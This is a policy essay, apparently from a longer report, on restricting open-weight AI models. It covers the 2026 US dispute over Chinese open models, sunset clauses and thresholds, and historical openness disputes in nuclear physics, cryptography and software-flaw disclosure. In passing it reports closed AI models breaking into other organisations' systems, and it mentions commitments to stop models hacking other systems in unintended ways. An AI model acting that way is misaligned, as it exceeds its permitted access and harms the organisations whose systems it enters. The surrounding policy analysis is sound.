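Kahn defends regulation with the example of restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them, despite food-safety rules that large chains can probably follow more cheaply. The example shows that regulation can coexist with competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI. A rule that closes one restaurant leaves diners with thousands of others, but so few companies are both able to train a frontier model and willing to publish it that losing even one could noticeably reduce competition.

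### Whether restriction drives people abroad

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that American restrictions push users toward Chinese models. Its main example is the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were unavailable for 18 days from 12 June 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after they went down. R Street says developers in cities such as Jakarta and Nairobi will use whatever is available and won't rely on technology that Washington can switch off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warns that rules against open models would make American AI less competitive and limit people's freedom to choose their tools.

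Neither gives a count of the users or companies that moved. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were talking about open models after the shutdown, which suggests interest but not switching. Traffic on Vercel's gateway is more informative. Most of Fable 5's earlier users there had not returned to it in July, and open models' share grew quickly over the summer. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the same period, and open models were much cheaper throughout. Some customers probably left because of the shutdown, but the figures don't distinguish them from those who wanted a better or cheaper model.

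The example also involves closed models. The Commerce Department's order cut off a service that people were using, but a rule against publishing new weights would leave existing copies in place. The shutdown therefore gives customers a good reason to want their own copy of a model. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond if developers could not publish the next one.

There is even less evidence that developers would move. R Street and Cato name no company that went abroad to avoid a restriction on open weights. American developers fell behind Chinese ones in open models while American law let them publish freely, so a ban cannot explain China's lead. A future ban might still widen that lead, since companies that wanted to run a model themselves would have to choose a foreign one. The best test would compare the number and quality of American open releases before and after a rule with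 those from countries without one.

R Street also argues that restricting one model does little to contain an ability. It reports that within weeks of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by coordinating several older open models. This is good evidence that the ability to find flaws was already spreading. But no open model came close to Mythos Preview at writing attacks until GLM-5.3 in August, so Anthropic's restriction seems to have delayed the more dangerous ability by about four months.

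### Rules that outlive their purpose

Howard warned that the effects of restricting AI development might be impossible to undo. He compared badly designed regulation to leaded petrol, which companies kept selling because it was profitable, for decades after they could have developed safer alternatives. The comparison supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because leaded petrol spread widely before governments restricted it, and the companies that profited from it made restriction harder. A dangerous open model with a large industry built on it would resemble leaded petrol more closely than a safety rule would.

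There are better reasons to expect some restrictions to last. A licensing agency's staff would depend on the rule for their jobs, and licensed developers would benefit from having fewer competitors. The start-ups that might gain most from repeal could not lobby for it, because the rule would have kept them from being founded. Olson's collective action problem, which can prevent a restriction from being adopted, would therefore help keep this one in place.

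The size of the open-model industry makes a restriction less likely to last. Nvidia, cloud companies and model hosts could afford a long campaign for repeal. They would have less influence if the restriction had already shrunk the market for open models, so repeal might be easiest in the first few years.

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American scientist who had led a large research laboratory, described another way restrictions can become entrenched. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that secrecy gradually corrupts the institutions that use it. He was writing about peacetime military technology, and by "openness" he meant public access to the information needed for public decisions.

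Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Outsiders can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political struggle, which the stronger side wins whether or not it is right.

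He called corruption "a progressive disease". Staff see colleagues hide failures or win promotion through secrecy and go unpunished, so they do the same. As the practice spreads, the rules against it become harder to enforce. He thought secrecy could still be effective for a short time, as in the Second World War, when new scientific organisations recruited people who had not yet learned these habits.

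An agency that restricted AI models would have good reasons for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helped create a virus could help someone repeat it. But an official who had blocked a harmless model could give the same reasons to hide the mistake. *Security Classification of Information* describes the general problem that citizens and even legislators have to accept the judgement of officials who claim inside knowledge. The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in a private letter, so outsiders could not properly examine the reasons for it.

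Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, including himself, are biased towards openness, and he offered little evidence that secret organisations steadily decline. Intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, although their secrecy would make a decline hard to see. Private companies keep their research secret and often do well, but their customers can leave, whereas developers who needed a licence could not choose another licensing agency.

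His argument also applies to closed AI laboratories, which may cling to mistaken beliefs about the safety of their own models. He wanted governments to fund open research separate from their secret programmes, so that the public could judge policy for itself. This remedy did not require publishing everything. In AI, universities could study smaller open models while an agency published its test methods and the reasons for its decisions. This would prevent much of the corruption he feared without releasing dangerous weights.

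### Sunset clauses and rising thresholds

American restrictions on AI have so far been easy to end. The January 2025 export rule ended before most of it took effect, and the June 2026 shutdown lasted 18 days. But both hurt wealthy American companies, and neither lasted long enough for many people to gain a stake in keeping it. A rule that suited the leading laboratories might survive much longer.

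Legislators can limit this danger with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons expired this way in 2004, after ten years. But Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring surveillance powers permanent. A sunset clause makes supporters of a rule defend it again, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will end.

A rule can also come to cover more developers without anyone changing it. Suppose a government restricts every model that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that much computing costs $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training will cost about $3 million after ten years. A rule written for a few giant companies would then apply to universities and small businesses too.

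A threshold that rises over time would prevent this. China's draft export controls come close to having one, because they cover models in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards, and a model leaves the top ten when enough better ones appear. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic would be just as dangerous after the controls stopped covering it.

Seger and colleagues suggest a sounder reason for raising a threshold. They would keep some models closed "at least initially" and publish them once defences had improved enough. A model good at hacking, for instance, might become safe to publish once companies had fixed the flaws it could find. Someone would still have to judge when the defences were good enough, and an official might never approve publication if they would be blamed for an attack but not for a lost benefit.

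### Comparing the two kinds of lock-in

Restriction is easier to reverse than release, because a legislature can repeal a restriction but no government can recall published weights. In the Hear This Idea interview, Seger called this contrast somewhat overstated, because hosting sites can keep most casual misusers from getting a model. But this does less to stop determined attackers, who are the main reason for restricting the most dangerous models.

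The possibility of repeal is worth little if repeal never comes. Take the earlier waiting example (benefits of 1 a month for two years, and a loss of 600 if the model is dangerous), but suppose the six-month restriction never ends, even for a safe model, and nobody gets any of the benefits:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting six months | Value if the restriction never ends |
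| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 21 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 2% | 12 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 5% | −6 | 17.1 | 0 |

If the chance of danger is 5%, even a permanent restriction is better than publishing now. If it is 0.5%, publishing is better than either a temporary or a permanent restriction. At 2%, a temporary restriction is better than publishing unless it has more than about a 32% chance of becoming permanent.

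These figures leave out the benefits people would still get from a closed version of the model, which make a permanent restriction less harmful. They also leave out the concentration of power that Howard and Brooks fear, which makes the restriction more harmful, and foreign releases, which could make it pointless.

Opponents who argue that restrictions last would have to show that temporary rules of this kind often become permanent, even with sunset clauses. To support Howard's larger fear, they would also need evidence that privileged access to the best models gives companies or officials power that courts, elections and competitors cannot check. Supporters of a restriction have to show that the danger is large enough to justify the risk of the rule becoming permanent. They should also be able to say who could end the rule and what evidence would oblige them to do so.

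## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open models

In the summer of 2026 the US government considered restricting Chinese open models, then held off after American companies objected. Open release had been normal for several years by then, so the dispute is the closest thing yet to a test of the lock-in claim. The test is imperfect because most of the proposed measures would have limited what American companies could use while leaving Chinese developers free to publish.

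### Failed attempts in 2025

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several proposals that officials had already considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have meant Americans needed a licence to access their models. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Two security bodies considered publishing a warning.

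Other officials, who feared that regulation would hold back innovation, stopped all these efforts. Open models still handled little American traffic (7% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway that December), so the proposals failed before much of the industry depended on open weights. By July 2026 some of the officials who opposed restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and colleagues who worried more about national security had gained influence.

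### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind tests, developers preferred Kimi K3's front-end web code to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens, high for a Chinese model but well below its American competitors' prices.

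Both sides in Washington cited K3 to support their arguments. The next day David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, warned in a post that America was "tying itself in knots", partly because of a recent push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Axios interpreted the post as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

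Officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models saw K3 as a reason to try again. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks debating what to do. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. One of Axios's sources expected purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure to make companies drop Chinese models, more slowly than a ban would.

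The public threats were about theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Moonshot denied this, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. Its statement also described distillation as a widespread practice in both countries, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated it.

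Kratsios was careful to defend open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he called legitimate distillation a vital part of open innovation and objected only to covert, industrial-scale copying. This distinction would have let the administration punish Moonshot without opposing open weights. But it would have been a poor way to control dangerous models, because a company that trained an equally capable model without covert copying could still publish it.

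In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. There is no sign that it had blacklisted Moonshot by early December.

### The letter of 24 July

Start-ups were among the first to object. Nearly 200 of them asked President Trump that week not to cut off the open models they build on, Fierce Network reports. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X.

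The letter had 25 signatories at first and 132 by 28 July (Caixin Global, 2026). It had 235 on 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). A later August version on Microsoft's website lists 273.

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. An interviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations later included both among the original 25 signatories, but reports from the time agree that they signed late. Amazon had joined by 28 July, but Anthropic never signed.

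Chinese models had prompted the letter, but it did not mention China. The signatories opposed a ban on open weights, "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, and sweeping limits on distillation. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools.

They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They accepted that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern, and wanted the government to address it through targeted legal and commercial measures. But they argued that closed models have risks too, because outsiders may not notice when one fails, and relying on a few of them gives a country single points of failure.

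The signatories praised testing without saying whether it should be compulsory or what should happen to a model that failed. This vagueness probably helped attract more signatories. Google signed the letter even though Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed ten days earlier that an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, test frontier models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding.

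### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models. He argued that such a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

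Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Anthropic's statement points out that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret. If so, restricting the models that Chinese companies publish would do nothing about it. His second worry was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open models might pose more of this risk than closed ones.

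He asked for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He thinks Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier despite the shortage of chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

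Only the testing requirement would apply directly to the publication of weights. Amodei acknowledged that the requirement would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

Under Anthropic's earlier proposal, the government could block a model that failed its tests. An open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed, because its developer can't monitor users or stop them from removing the safeguards. Critics who said Anthropic wanted to ban open models were wrong about its stated position, but its policies together could still stop developers from publishing many of the strongest ones.

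Amodei and the signatories agreed that the government should not ban open weights and should use targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They disagreed about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories said it does, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests can show whether a model can write a working attack, but they are less useful for predicting whether attackers or defenders will adopt the model faster after release.

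### The August decision

In June, President Trump ordered the government to create a voluntary programme for testing the most advanced AI models before release. On 4 August, officials described the programme to several AI companies and said it would not include open-weight models.

News reports disagreed about which open models the officials meant. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, presented the decision as an exemption for Chinese models. Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for American ones.

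Axios' *Scoop* (2026) resolves the disagreement by reporting the definition. The programme covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, which excludes all open-weight models, whatever country they come from. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) supports this reading, citing three people who said the programme would not apply to open-weight models. So does The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters story that gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. The government had not published the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, so all these accounts depend on people who knew about the private discussions.

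The exemption made little difference to Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer their models for American tests. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the programme "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He added that officials were still negotiating separately over whether to restrict the use of Chinese models.

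American developers had more reason to care. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the voluntary review was risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. The exemption spared Nvidia and Meta this pressure when they published weights, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies the review might include open models later.

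According to the Times report cited by The Decoder, the administration also retreated from measures against Chinese models after the outcry from Silicon Valley and focused on making American models more competitive. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act had the same aim.

### From September to the midterm elections

In late September the White House released a voluntary agreement with AI companies on the most capable systems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities during training and use, prevent the models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, hire outside evaluators and have an independent board committee oversee the work. A company can do most of this for an open model before publishing it, but it can't monitor copies that other people run.

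Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 29 September, and in October China proposed export controls of its own. There is no sign that the US government responded to either by adding open models to its testing programme.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the elections had not changed any federal law by December.

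They did improve the prospects for mandatory testing. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for it in July, according to Shepard and Eastland. On 4 August, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress to make testing permanent, but only for the most advanced American-made models. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would let states keep stricter AI laws, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes specifically concerns open weights.

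States might act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. These could copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and add stricter tests for both open and closed models.

Meanwhile, Washington was paying more attention to chips than to weights. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties also wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. These measures are close to Amodei's first request. They could make strong Chinese models harder to train, but would not stop anyone from publishing one.

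### Four explanations

Four explanations for the government's restraint are that a norm protected open models, that companies protected their profits, that rivalry with China discouraged restrictions, and that officials had too little evidence of harm. They lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should defend open models | What the government should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm of open release | Many people who gain nothing from it | Leave open models alone, even at some cost |
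| Commercial interest | Companies that profit from open models, but not their competitors | Drop the measures that would cost those companies most |
| Rivalry with China | People who think open models help America compete | Promote American open models and restrict Chinese ones |
| Weak evidence of harm | People who think the tests show little danger | Wait for evidence of serious danger, then act |

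#### Norm of open release

Some signatories, including the Linux Foundation and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, had little obvious money at stake. Google and OpenAI signed although they keep their best models closed, much as people publicly endorse norms they don't follow. Anthropic didn't sign, and came under enough pressure that it explained why in public.

However, Sacks and other critics accused Anthropic of trying to stop competitors from publishing weights, not of keeping Claude closed. The signatories also defended a developer's freedom to publish, which is weaker than an expectation that it will, since a company can support this freedom without ever releasing a model.

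Refusing to sign does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called the company the most isolated of the leading AI companies but noted that business customers were still paying its premium prices.

#### Commercial interest

Commercial interest explains more of the list of signatories. Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to oppose it. Nvidia sells more chips when capable models are free. Replit, whose service runs on other companies' models, wanted cheaper ones, and its president said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Many of the other signatories are model hosts, cloud companies or investors in start-ups.

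OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because it competes with Chinese open models as Anthropic does. The New York Times reported that both companies had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Forlini suggests that OpenAI worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, soon after the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

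This is plausible, but a commercial explanation that can account for both a closed developer that signed and another that refused would have been little use for predicting what either would do. The explanation works better for chip makers, hosts and start-ups, whose interests all pointed the same way.

#### Rivalry with China

The simplest form of the rivalry explanation fails, because the administration shelved its measures against Chinese models and included those models in its August exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed American companies more than Chinese competition.

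Rivalry with China influenced the arguments on all sides, so it cannot explain why one side won. Sacks cited Kimi K3 to argue against pre-release approval, and national security officials cited it to argue for restrictions. The senators who wanted permanent testing warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more attractive.

The administration might also have held back to protect Xi Jinping's planned visit in September, even if it did not care about openness. Beijing warned on 27 July that it would retaliate against American penalties on its AI companies, Shepard and Eastland report. Industry officials told the Times that they expected no hard measures before the visit.

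#### Weak evidence of harm

On 23 July, the day before Huang published the letter, the British and American testing institutes reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently broken into other organisations' systems. This evidence gave officials good reason to test closed models first.

But officials could have left out Kimi K3 without exempting all open models, by limiting the programme to models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. By covering only closed models, they also exempted any open model that later became as dangerous as the closed ones.

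GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced later in August, came much closer to that level. If weak evidence had been the main reason for the exemption, officials should have reconsidered it once CAISI and Anthropic published their findings in September. There is no sign that they did, but the programme is secret, so they may have changed it without saying so. Three months is also a short time for a government to revise a policy.

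### Why one dispute cannot separate them

Kimi K3 was Chinese, open, popular with American companies and still less capable at hacking than frontier models, so under each of the four explanations, someone had a reason not to restrict it. The explanations could be easier to tell apart if an American company planned to publish a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview and few businesses wanted it. Fear of angering Beijing would then not be a reason for restraint, and there would be little commercial lobbying. If the government still let the company publish the model despite clear evidence of danger, it would probably be following a norm.

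The public also knows little about why officials changed their minds. Most accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to make their own side look stronger. Huang met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary in the week before the August decision, according to Mitchell, but that doesn't show that he persuaded them.

The restrictions might have failed without any campaign, as the 2025 proposals did. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Bureau of Industry and Security had added few companies to the Entity List and was struggling to issue new rules. It had not yet replaced even the Biden administration's rule on AI chips. The bureau might therefore not have restricted Moonshot, whatever people thought of open models.

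The campaign supports the idea that earlier releases create opponents of later restriction, since nearly 200 start-ups wrote to defend models they were already building on. But a ban on using Chinese models would have disrupted their existing products, so their opposition is weak evidence of how hard they would fight a rule that covered only future models.

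## How openness fared in four earlier fields

Older disputes over openness are easier to judge than the 2026 dispute over AI models because their outcomes are known. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers, security researchers and virologists all customarily published their findings, and in each field someone eventually asked them to withhold something.

### Nuclear fission

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that in 1935, before there was anything to hide, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the particular chain reaction he had in mind would not work. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

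In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If the split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research into this possibility secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming that a bomb would work and taking precautions.

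On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. Szilard at first asked for nothing definite, but promised to send a cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive private copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold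 future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

The plan let physicists keep their credit, which should have mattered a great deal if Heesen is right about why scientists share. But the French did not trust others to follow it. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If someone else published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they considered much closer to being achieved than a bomb. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany, and Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. In early April he cabled that he thought they should publish.

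Accounts differ on what decided the matter. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's history of the bomb project, blamed a letter that an American group had sent to *Physical Review* before joining the agreement. Weart points to an American news release that wrongly suggested the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. Joliot told Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory likely to work on the question. He may have been softening a refusal, but the condition was reasonable, because a single group that kept publishing could make everyone else's silence useless.

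On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both began official research into nuclear energy.

Szilard wrote to Joliot in July that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, so it might still be possible to create "a sort of second line of defense". He was right. In 1940 he withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually took Szilard's side. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon for their reactors and relied on a rare form of hydrogen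 that they could never get enough of.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without noticing its connection to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would decide which papers to withhold, and the authors could publish later with the original date attached. Germany was overrunning France, and the editors agreed within weeks. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

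The system was voluntary, and Smyth reports that it was still nominally in effect in June 1945, although most physicists had by then moved to secret war work and had little to submit. It also unintentionally drew attention to the missing research. TIME noted during the war that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried anything on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that other countries must be building a bomb and that the Soviet Union should do the same. Soviet spies later learned far more from inside the American project than any journal would have printed.

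Breit's promise to the authors was kept, and the voluntary restriction ended soon after the war. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, listed 18 withheld papers and letters in March 1946 and asked colleagues whether it was wise to print them. Many appeared in the April issue, including two on the discovery of plutonium that had waited since early 1941. But that same year Congress imposed a compulsory restriction that still exists. The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists objected that there was "no secret to be kept".

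### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the US government had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography within the country. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if someone was listening to everything they sent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had developed it without using classified material.

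Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the conflict that followed. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman the university could not go to jail for him. At a symposium that October Hellman presented two students' papers himself, because Stanford would have found the students harder to defend. The government took no action.

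Hellman had once tried to avoid this conflict by asking the NSA which topics to leave alone, but the agency would not tell him. He also had a practical reason to publish, because he expected businesses that relied on computers to need encryption. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA that summer, knew of no buyers of encryption except governments and drug dealers until he went to California and asked the researchers about their work.

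The government also used patent law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that in 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. Inman then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress wanted to loosen restrictions on trade, and the proposal failed.

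Inman settled for voluntary review. A group of academics and the NSA's general counsel drew up a plan under which researchers sent the agency their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, but could ignore its advice. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, both of which it settled with the authors. The system suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily copy it.

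Davida was the group's only dissenter. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through as more people entered the field. Opinions of the system differed even while it was running, and a law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged it a failure. Inman recalled that the system "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

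The NSA did better where it did not need researchers' consent. When IBM's encryption method was about to become a national standard, the agency pressed the company to weaken it by shortening its keys from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits meant that an attacker trying every key had 1/256 as many to try.

Export controls, which treated encryption software as a weapon, lasted longest. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the government used these rules to limit what researchers presented at open meetings in the United States that foreigners might attend. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence for the program,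 a paper about it and a set of instructions in plain English. He sued, and they later dropped their claim that the paper needed one. By the late 1990s an American could send a book of encryption code abroad without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk.

Bernstein won in May 1999, when two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). They objected mainly that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that no court could review the result. The government had not argued that publication would cause immediate harm, so the judges did not decide whether it could restrict code whose publication would. The court later withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept.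 of Justice*).

The US Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post open-source encryption code online without a review, provided they told the bureau where to find it. Americans still could not knowingly send the code to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, and many sales of other encryption products to foreign governments still needed a licence.

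The lawsuit may have hastened this change but did not start it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes earlier relaxations, including one in 1998, before Bernstein's victory on appeal. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the new rules to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* also credits privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* finds that the controls were already failing to stop the spread of cryptography in the early 1990s. By 1999 online shops and banks needed encryption every day, so the companies that wanted the rules changed were far richer and more numerous than Hellman's few allies in 1977.

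Inman later said that the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, because few people outside governments bothered to encrypt their messages. After foreign spies stole designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he wished strong civilian encryption had arrived sooner. Hellman had regrets too, though he still thought most of what he did was right. He realised that he had chosen to fight because it would make him influential, before working out whether publication was safe, and that he might have done the same with something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

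### Software flaws

Security researchers began to publish full details of software flaws because they were tired of secrecy. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, and the US government paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT, to coordinate the response to such attacks. CERT passed reports of flaws to the companies that made the software and said little in public until a fix was ready. Some companies took many months to fix a flaw or did nothing. From 1993 researchers posted the details to a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with code that showed how to exploit the flaw. They argued that users deserved a warning and that companies acted only when someone embarrassed them.

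Software companies wanted researchers to show more restraint. In October 2001, after two destructive worms had spread through Microsoft's products, the company's security manager Scott Culp called for an end to "information anarchy". He complained that researchers were handing attackers ready-made weapons. Defenders of full disclosure, such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, replied that for years, when people reported flaws privately, companies had neglected security.

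Threats were a poor way to keep security flaws secret. In 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at a security company, planned to give a talk about a weakness in the Cisco routers that carried much of the internet's traffic. Cisco and his employer tried to stop him, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. He then agreed in a legal settlement not to discuss the material again, but copies of the slides were already online.

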